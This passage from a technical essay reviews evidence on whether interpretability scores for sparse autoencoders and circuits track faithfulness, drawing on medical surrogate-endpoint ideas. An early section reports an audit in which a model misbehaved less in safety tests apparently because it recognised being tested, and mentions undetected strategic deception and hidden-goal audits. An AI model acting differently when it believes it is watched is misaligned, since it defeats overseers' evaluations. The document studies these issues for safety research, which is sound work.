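Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes this case from the experience of the company's interpretability team. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reconstructed activations with less error. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with slightly less error could do. The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were useful, however, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

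The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. The model's rate of bad behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Researchers who judged methods only by reconstruction error would have had no reason to try such a simple method.

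In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues take the milder position that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible as well as by how well it explains models. They also argue that a method should have to beat ordinary alternatives such as rewriting the prompt, which often steers a model's behaviour better. They add that a successful intervention is evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

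The researcher Leo Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a fix can work for reasons nobody understands and then stop working without warning. Future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and Gao expects real understanding to carry over better than a collection of fixes. Gao also disputes that faithfulness gives researchers too little feedback, because they can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from an explanation and see whether the model still works. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so Gao sees plenty of room to measure progress by moving to stricter tests. One commenter answers that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that models often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes even partial explanations hard to verify.

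Gao's objection seems right about what practical success can prove. Google DeepMind accepts that its tasks are stand-ins for the real goal of making future models safe, and that people can optimise too hard for them. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test set and still miss all strategic deception. In medical terms, the practical task is another surrogate, and researchers would have to validate it too.

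So far, measured faithfulness has also been a poor guide to usefulness. Dhaini and colleagues put models' explanations into prompts as worked examples and recorded how many new questions the models answered correctly. Compared with choosing explanations at random, choosing those with the highest faithfulness scores raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, and choosing those with the lowest reduced it by about 4. Results varied widely, and on mathematics problems, selecting by one faithfulness test raised one model's accuracy by 37 points and lowered another's by 41. The experiment is weak evidence on whether faithful explanations are useful, because the models had originally got the example questions wrong and wrote the explanations after learning the correct answers. The explanations could therefore hardly describe how the models had first answered.

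The appropriate endpoint depends on the decision. If a developer only wants to reduce some bad behaviour, the outcome that matters is how often it occurs, and a faithfulness metric adds little. But the conclusion of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit was useful only if the researchers were right about what the direction does, which is a question about faithfulness. If subtracting the direction had simply damaged the model, the 8% would not show how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. Google DeepMind notes that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty in this kind of work.

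Some practical tasks come closer to testing faithfulness. In one that Google DeepMind recommends, one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another team tries to find it. The right answer is known, as in a ground-truth model, but the model can be much larger and more realistic. But the second team might find the goal just by questioning the model, and its success would then be no evidence that its account of the model's internals was correct.

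## Do sparse autoencoder scores track what they stand for?

Among interpretability methods, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the closest equivalent to the series of trials required in medicine. Researchers have trained hundreds of SAEs and computed the same scores for each. On synthetic data, they also know which features an SAE should have found.

We can treat each trained SAE as a treatment and a randomly initialised SAE as the control, so the treatment's effect on a score is the trained SAE's score minus the control's. Every trained SAE has the same control, so subtracting the control's score doesn't change their order. To test trial-level surrogacy, we therefore need to check whether the SAEs with better scores are also more faithful. Several of the studies below report the numbers needed for this check, though they don't use these terms.

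Most of these studies compare many SAEs on a single model, which is like testing many drugs in one hospital. The ovarian cancer trials had the opposite limitation, because they compared only two treatments across many hospitals.

### Comparing two rankings

These studies mostly report rank correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau counts pairs:

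tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Suppose a metric ranks four SAEs 1, 2, 3, 4 and their true faithfulness ranking is 1, 3, 2, 4. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation is 0.8. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs the metric orders correctly is (1 + tau) / 2, which is 83% here.

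Like diagnosticity, rank correlations ignore the size of each difference, so they can't provide a surrogate threshold effect.

### Reconstruction and feature recovery

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,384 synthetic features, imitates several properties that language models probably have. Most of its features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Some features tend to occur together, and a few are common while most are rare. About 34 are active at a time. The recommended SAE has room for only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real models presumably also have fewer features than the models do.

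Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use two main measures of how well an SAE recovers the true features:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned feature with a different true feature and averages the similarity of their directions. A pair scores 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- F1 measures whether a learned feature is active on the same inputs as the true feature it most resembles. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls with both false alarms and misses.

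They trained five designs of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the data using only the first part of their dictionary, had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time by choosing the one that best fits what remains unexplained, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. The best F1 was only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97.

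The team then varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the true features overlap more, and most designs reconstructed the data less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better but recovered the true features less well. Apparently, their flexible way of choosing features lets them use accidental overlaps to fit the activations with the wrong features.

A developer who switched to Matching Pursuit would therefore see reconstruction improve while recovery declined. This is a case of the surrogate paradox if better reconstruction otherwise goes with better recovery, and there is some evidence that it does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained eight SAEs on the same synthetic data, using four designs at two sparsity settings, none with Matching Pursuit. Across those eight SAEs, reconstruction and recovery had a Spearman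 correlation of 0.98. Anyone who saw only these results would think reconstruction was an almost perfect surrogate, and would be misled if they then applied it to Matching Pursuit. Doctors face the same problem when they apply a surrogate to a new class of drug.

The two teams disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which came last for recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' results. The teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that some features of Matryoshka SAEs never became active at low settings, and they changed the training to reduce this. It isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Even when the true features are known, the ranking of designs seems to depend on how researchers train and measure them.

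A metric can also rank SAEs correctly but overstate their quality. On simpler synthetic data with independent features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### The wrong sparsity level

An SAE reconstructs better if it can use more features at once. Researchers call the average number of active features L0, so a low L0 means a sparse SAE. They usually compare designs at the same L0 and treat its value as a matter of preference.

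*Sparse but Wrong*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argues that there is a correct L0 and that an SAE learns the wrong features if its L0 is higher or lower. If L0 is too low, the SAE improves its reconstruction by blending features that tend to occur together.

For example, suppose features A and B point in perpendicular directions and have strength 1 when active. B appears only when A does, in 80% of those cases. The SAE can use only one feature to represent both.

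- If it learns the true feature A, its squared error is 1 whenever B is present, which averages 0.8.
- If it learns a blend halfway between A and B, its squared error is 0 when both are present and 0.5 when A is alone, which averages 0.1.

The blend reconstructs far better, even though it matches neither true feature.

In a toy model with 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time, a trained SAE limited to one active feature reconstructed the data much better than an SAE with the true features and the same limit, even though the trained SAE's features had almost no relation to the true ones. When the limit was 11, the trained SAE found every true feature.

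Reconstruction is therefore not a safe guide even when comparing SAEs at the same L0. If that L0 is too low, the SAE with less error may be the one that blends features more. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. It also proposes a way to estimate the right L0. In toy models, the estimate matches the true value. In language models, where the true value is unknown, it matches the L0 at which SAEs do best on the sparse probing test.

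### Other scores against known features

Sparse probing is one of several scores researchers use because they distrust reconstruction. It selects the few learned features that best distinguish, say, French text from other text, and trains a simple classifier on them alone. High accuracy suggests that the SAE has a feature, or a small group of features, for French.

Two other scores work by removing features:

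- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise a profession partly from gender. Researchers remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most for recognising one profession. A good SAE should lose that profession while classifiers for other professions still work.

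Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) built versions of these three tests for SynthSAEBench and applied them to 35 SAEs (five designs at seven sparsity levels). The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and the two measures of recovery. The sparse probing rows cover single true features that the SAEs had the capacity to learn.

| Score | Features used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
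|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 across all the tasks it should have been able to handle, including combinations of features. But with 16 features, it couldn't separate good SAEs from better ones on single features, because almost all of them scored above 0.99 even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

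At its standard setting, TPP had no relationship with MCC, and SAEs with a better F1 tended to score worse on TPP. TPP tracked MCC better when researchers removed more features, but it then did so even more closely on tasks about features that the SAEs had no room to learn. In that setting, TPP was probably not measuring how cleanly an SAE had separated the features it did learn.

SCR was a reasonable guide when 10 features were removed but became misleading as that number rose to 500. Its behaviour also varied on altered versions of the synthetic model. Even at the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. One plausible reason is that a perfect SAE has very few features for the unwanted concept, so removing more than those also destroys useful information. When an SAE spreads the concept over many features, removing them all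 can look like an improvement.

These correlations are imprecise. Even if the true correlation were zero, a sample of 35 would often give values of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction, and the SAEs are not independent because they share five designs. This makes it hard to tell a useless score from a weak one, but SCR's swing from +0.65 to −0.64 is too large to attribute to chance.

Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability scores this way because the invented features have no meaning for a language model to describe. These scores, which are among the most widely used for SAEs, therefore lack this kind of validation against known features.

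### Noise and training on a real model

Noise can also make a score misleading. Chanin took one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and computed each score five times with different random seeds. Because the SAE stayed the same, any variation came from the test. Chanin then calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single comparison to count as reliable.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
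|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, the score difference needed to tell two SAEs apart is almost as large as the average score. A developer who runs the test once on each SAE therefore learns very little about which is better.

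Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP fell as training went on, and SCR also fell at its standard setting for two of the four SAEs. Ranking SAEs by these scores would therefore favour ones that had barely started training. Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so this evidence depends on the assumption that training generally makes an SAE better. The assumption seems reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison with known features.

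The four SAEs were deliberately very different, but developers more often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For nine others, each set of starting points gave a different winner. The scores' rankings were also less correlated with one another, averaging 0.08 for the similar SAEs compared with 0.44 for the very different ones.

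Even a valid surrogate would be of limited use for decisions that depend on such small differences, much as a small trial can't establish that a drug's effect on a surrogate has passed the required threshold. Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs. To average out that variation, developers would have to train each variant several times.

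### Do the scores agree on real models?

SAEBench, the suite that Chanin audited, contains results for over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict an SAE's other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels.

Similarly, larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but worsened absorption in most designs. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because more specific features activate instead. For instance, a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest.

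These results compare surrogates with other surrogates, so they can't show which ones track faithfulness. Two of the scores that favoured Matryoshka SAEs were SCR and TPP, which Chanin now advises against using. SCR agreed with true recovery on synthetic data when 10 features were removed, but its correlation with MCC was −0.31 when 50 were removed. The main SCR results fall between these, at 20 features. Matryoshka SAEs also led on absorption and sparse probing, so their success doesn't depend only on SCR and TPP.

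Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that their synthetic data reproduce this pattern of poor reconstruction with otherwise strong results, and they treat the match as evidence that the data are realistic. This argument is partly circular, because the pattern in real models is evidence about feature recovery only if SAEBench's other scores measure recovery, and researchers need the synthetic data to check whether they do.

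Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

### Interpretability and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the automated interpretability scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with how well their features steered a model. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six sparsity levels. To calculate each SAE's steering score, they strengthened one feature at a time, such as a feature for cake, while the model responded to an ordinary instruction. A language model then rated whether the response involved the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

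Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. If both scores followed a bell curve, the ordinary correlation would be about 0.45, well below the 0.85 that counts as high for medical surrogates.

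The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs.

| Average number of active features (L0) | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | +0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | +0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | +0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The negative values in the bottom rows are only weak evidence that the relationship reverses when SAEs use many features at once. Each row has only 15 SAEs, and random rankings would produce a tau at least as far from zero as −0.22 in 28% of cases. The evidence for a decline from +0.54 to around zero is stronger. A developer could reasonably give the interpretability score some weight when comparing very sparse SAEs for steering, and little or none when comparing dense ones.

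Wang and colleagues next selected the features in each SAE that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering considerably, but the size of the improvement was almost unrelated to interpretability (tau −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is wider for the most effective features. However, they measured improvement as a percentage of the original steering score, so the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage for an SAE that already steered well. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features.

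Steering also differs from faithfulness. Adding a "cake" direction to a model's activations could make it write about cake even if the model never uses that direction itself. A feature that correctly tracks whether the previous word was plural might be faithful but useless for changing the topic. The study is therefore evidence about whether interpretability scores predict control, not whether they predict faithfulness. SAEs have also been disappointing in detection tasks, another practical use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no way of combining SAEs with ordinary classifiers that consistently beat ordinary classifiers alone.

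### Random baselines

If a score stands for faithfulness, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with mostly random features should do badly on it. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder stores the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores with three baselines that restricted what the SAE could learn. The first had random, fixed decoder directions, and the second had a random, fixed encoder. In the third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

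Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B. The "causal editing" score measures whether changing an SAE's features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. These are the results for one common design:

| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
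| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the SAE with directions near their random start and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

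The baselines match trained SAEs less closely than the headline comparison suggests, since no single baseline equalled the trained SAE on every score. Trained SAEs were significantly better on variation explained in all 30 comparisons across two models, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each comparison had only three training runs per SAE, so the remaining cases may reflect small samples rather than equal performance.

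The strongest baseline is also far from random. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these SAEs have almost no chance of closely matching an arbitrary true feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to do well on the tests. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows about 0.3 with a true feature, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The SAEs with completely fixed parts are a cleaner test, and their causal editing scores were clearly lower.

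In another model and a later layer of Gemma, trained and random SAEs all scored between about 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. These similar scores may only mean that none of the SAEs could make the edit.

Chanin's audit includes a more extreme control, though it is not a direct reply. The control is an SAE with a random encoder and random directions, and about as many active features as a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B. It did worse than the trained SAE on all six scores, including automated interpretability (0.69 vs. 0.79) and causal editing (0.29 vs. 0.70). On sparse probing with five features, it still reached 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE. A developer can therefore use the scores to detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but one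 who saw 0.74 without a baseline might think the SAE was decent.

Another test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that SAEs for untrained models often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to SAEs for trained ones. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The features found in untrained models could still be faithful, because even an untrained network carries information about which word it has received, so a feature for a single word can be both accurate and easy to describe.

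Another of Chanin's controls is more worrying for sparse probing, the score that did best against known features. Chanin shuffled the directions in a trained SAE, so that each feature kept its pattern of activity but received another feature's direction. The shuffled SAE badly misrepresents how the model represents its concepts. Its causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but its sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because they use only the encoder, which the shuffle left unchanged.

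Sparse probing nevertheless predicted MCC, which measures directions, probably because normal training improves the encoder and the directions together. That would make sparse probing a bystander surrogate, which predicts an outcome only because both have the same cause. It may work well for comparing SAEs trained in the usual ways but fail to detect when a new training method makes the directions worse.

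## Do circuit scores based on interventions identify the true mechanism?

Chanin's shuffled SAE kept nearly all of its score on tests that only observe when its features are active, but did much worse on causal editing, which changes the model's activations. Interventions can therefore expose errors that correlational tests miss. Circuits are a good test of the limits of this advantage, because researchers usually find and score them by activation patching, which is an intervention.

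### Patching as mediation analysis

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of a language model as mediators between its input and its output. It measures gender bias in GPT-2 by dividing the probability of "he" by that of "she". After "The nurse said that", the ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or 0.14. After "The man said that", it was 31.5% / 2.4%, or 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

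To find how much of this effect passes through a particular neuron, they ran the model in two more ways:

- For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has for "man".
- For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

Activation patching lets researchers set the mediator in a neural network directly and run the same sentence with and without the change. Medical researchers can do neither with a patient. Patching therefore avoids the confounding that makes mediation analysis unreliable in medicine.

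Patching estimates how much of a change in the input reaches the output through one part of the model. That part is the mediator, not the circuit's score. For the score to be a surrogate for faithfulness, circuits with better scores must also describe the model more accurately. An accurate patching estimate doesn't establish this, just as a randomised trial can measure a drug's effect on cholesterol very accurately without making cholesterol a good surrogate.

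### The circuit score

Earlier, the circuit score appeared as a ratio of two changes in probability. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it in a more general form:

score = (m(circuit) − m(baseline)) / (m(full model) − m(baseline))

Here m is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, where logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. For the baseline, researchers replace every component's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the baseline and 3.2 for the circuit, the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8.

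A circuit can get a perfect score of 1 because its errors cancel out. Suppose three components change the preference by +4, +1 and −1, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the first component scores 1, although it leaves out two components that the model uses. Adding the +1 component would raise the score to 1.25, so the more complete circuit would seem to match the model less well.

Dividing by the full model's change can also give a reasonable circuit a very bad score on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues, whose subject-verb example introduced the ratio, measured how far the score was from 1. For one prompt, the distance was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections but rose to around 80 when they allowed more connections. They found that such extreme values mostly occur when the full model's preference barely changes between the two prompts. For example, if the full model's change is 0.01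 and the circuit's is 0.11, the score is 11, although the changes differ by only 0.1. They consider this variation largely harmless but advise against comparing scores across prompts.

### Testing the score on known circuits

To check whether better-scoring circuits are closer to the true mechanism, researchers need models whose circuits they know, such as those compiled from programs with Tracr or the more natural networks in InterpBench.

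Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten InterpBench models. They added four tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand in ordinary trained models, mostly GPT-2 small. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither circuit had the advantage of keeping more of the model. Each circuit received two numbers:

- The score measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts.
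- Held-out agreement is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. (In a task about completing a range of years, it is how often the circuit gives a valid later year.)

The score misranks a pair if it prefers the circuit with lower held-out agreement.

Held-out agreement measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can do so without being the mechanism. Held-out agreement is therefore another surrogate, even in the InterpBench models, where the mechanism is known.

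Their own results suggest how large the gap could be. The discovery method EAP-IG produced 25 to 30 different circuits for each InterpBench model, of which at most one could be the known circuit. On nine of the ten models, these circuits agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. On the tenth, both reached 100%. Some of these circuits may still describe the right mechanism, because the known circuits include many connections that may do nothing. But a closer match to the full model's behaviour didn't identify the known circuit.

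The team tested four discovery methods. ACDC checks connections one at a time and removes those whose removal hardly changes the output. EAP estimates each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often the score misranked two circuits from the same method when activations outside the circuit were taken from another prompt ("resampled") and when they were set to zero.

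| Method | InterpBench, resampled | InterpBench, zero | Ordinary models, resampled | Ordinary models, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2% | 29.5% | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 5.7% | 24.4% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 51.9% | 20.6% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 16.2% | 38.9% | 13.2% | 42.9% |

With resampled activations, most of these mistakes were small. On the InterpBench models, the circuits wrongly ranked higher had held-out agreement only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower on average. For Edge-SP, the average gap was 0.12 points, or about 3 answers in 2,700. Geng and colleagues counted a misranking however small the gap, so chance differences between nearly equal circuits probably explain some of the 16.2%. The average gap was larger in the ordinary models, at 0.9 to 2 points.

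The comparison that comes closest to testing for the true mechanism involves no discovery method. Geng and colleagues altered known circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them, then compared each altered copy with the original. In one InterpBench model, the known circuit agreed with the full model 99.89% of the time. The score misranked only about 1% of these comparisons when activations were resampled, but 72% when they were set to zero. In the zeroing case, the circuit ranked higher had agreement that was on average 61 points lower. Since the known circuit's agreement was almost perfect, most of these mistakes must have involved ranking a much worse altered copy above it.

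This was one of the worst cases. In another of the ten models, the score never misranked the known circuit against an altered copy, whichever replacement the team used, but it misranked up to 18% of pairs of altered copies. So even a score that reliably ranks the true circuit above altered copies can be unreliable for choosing between imperfect circuits, which is the choice researchers face when they don't know a model's circuit.

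### The choice of replacement activations

The rise for ACDC from 8.4% to 51.9% shows that the choice of replacement activations can matter more than the circuit. With zeros as replacements, the score did no better than chance at choosing between ACDC's circuits. But the comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampled activations to calculate held-out agreement. It therefore shows that the two replacements lead to different rankings, but not that resampling is always right.

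A third common replacement is a component's average activation over many prompts. None of the three is consistently the safest. One of the hand-analysed circuits completes sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right completion is "Mary". When the team compared this circuit with altered copies, the score misranked 34% of pairs when the replacements were average activations and 4% when they were zeros. For the task about years, it misranked 2% with averages and 56% with zeros.

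Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to "context distortion". A circuit's components also take inputs from outside the circuit. When researchers replace those inputs, the components run under conditions that may never occur in the full model, and circuits that perform well under those conditions get higher scores.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 clear misrankings and restored the original activations on some connections outside the circuits. The ranking reversed in 96 cases, counting only restorations that also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the mistakes. But the search tried up to 50 restorations per case, which makes a success more likely, and restored activations can carry information that the circuit could not have computed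 itself. The researchers therefore use the procedure to diagnose misrankings and don't propose it as a better score.

Some researchers respond by reporting several scores. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package from Lexsi Labs that includes six diagnostics, partly because changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Using several scores helps if they fail in different cases. In Geng and colleagues' data, three formulas for comparing a circuit's output with the model's often failed together. For discovered circuits in ordinary models, all three ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

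### Testing connections or whole components

A circuit diagram usually shows components and the connections between them. Researchers can test only the connections in the diagram, or they can keep every outgoing connection of each component shown. The looser test lets information travel along routes that the diagram leaves out.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. The team used ACDC to find circuits for groups of words ranging from rare to common, then took the connections that all the groups shared.

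In the largest model, these shared connections alone gave the right answer about 12% of the time. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. A researcher who used this looser test on the largest model would have concluded that the shared circuit was nearly complete.

The looser test is valid for the weaker claim that these components are enough to carry out the task, but it is not evidence for the particular connections in the diagram. The InterpBench benchmark defines its known circuits by components, so Geng and colleagues had to convert them before testing connections. Copying only the listed connections could leave out signals that the original test preserved, so they kept every outgoing connection of each known component. In one model, this turned 30 listed connections into 587.

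### Many circuits for one behaviour

Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each of five groups of words on each model, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same group of words shared on average only 38% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits from different groups. Changing the words therefore added little to the variation between repeated runs.

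Yet when the team tested a circuit on examples drawn for another run with the same group of words, it was 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own examples. They conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. In all but the smallest model, swapping internal activations between groups of words also gave the expected answer at least 94% of the time. As a control, they trained small transformers to use two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

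A high score can't show that a circuit is *the* mechanism if many different circuits score about equally well. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work on very small networks that listed every possible explanation and found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error. One remedy is to make claims only about the connections that recur. In all but the smallest Pythia model, connections that appeared for at least three of the five groups of words recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Connections that appeared for only one group recovered none of it on their own and rarely reappeared in another run.

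More stable discovery methods would also help, but a stable method could still find the same wrong circuit every time. Wu and colleagues developed a variant of EAP-IG whose circuits usually change less than the original's when researchers draw new examples from the same dataset, and otherwise change about as much.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite mistake is also possible. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other listed the object in each box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, then asked what one box contained. They tested the circuits on each task separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

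| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the model probably handles the tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does at least as well as each specialised one, so a researcher couldn't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither.

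The same could happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or type of content, then tested each variant's circuit on the others. Across three models, both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one worked in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

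Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on phrasing. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence pattern, and the groups shared almost no connections. In one case, patching a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs made singular verbs more likely on another sentence. They doubt that researchers can ever find one complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in endless ways.

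Makou and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer that mechanisms differ just because their circuits don't overlap. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests are stronger evidence of a difference, because a circuit that fails on a variant is missing something needed for that variant. The findings are compatible, since Makou and colleagues changed only the words in a fixed pattern, while the other two teams changed the pattern itself. A circuit's score applies to the population of prompts on which researchers measured it.

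### Patching illusions

One component often represents several things at once, so researchers can also patch a single direction within its activations and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a direction can appear to locate information where the model doesn't use it.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x by way of three hidden values:

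- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x
- output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value of h₁ changes with the input but does not affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

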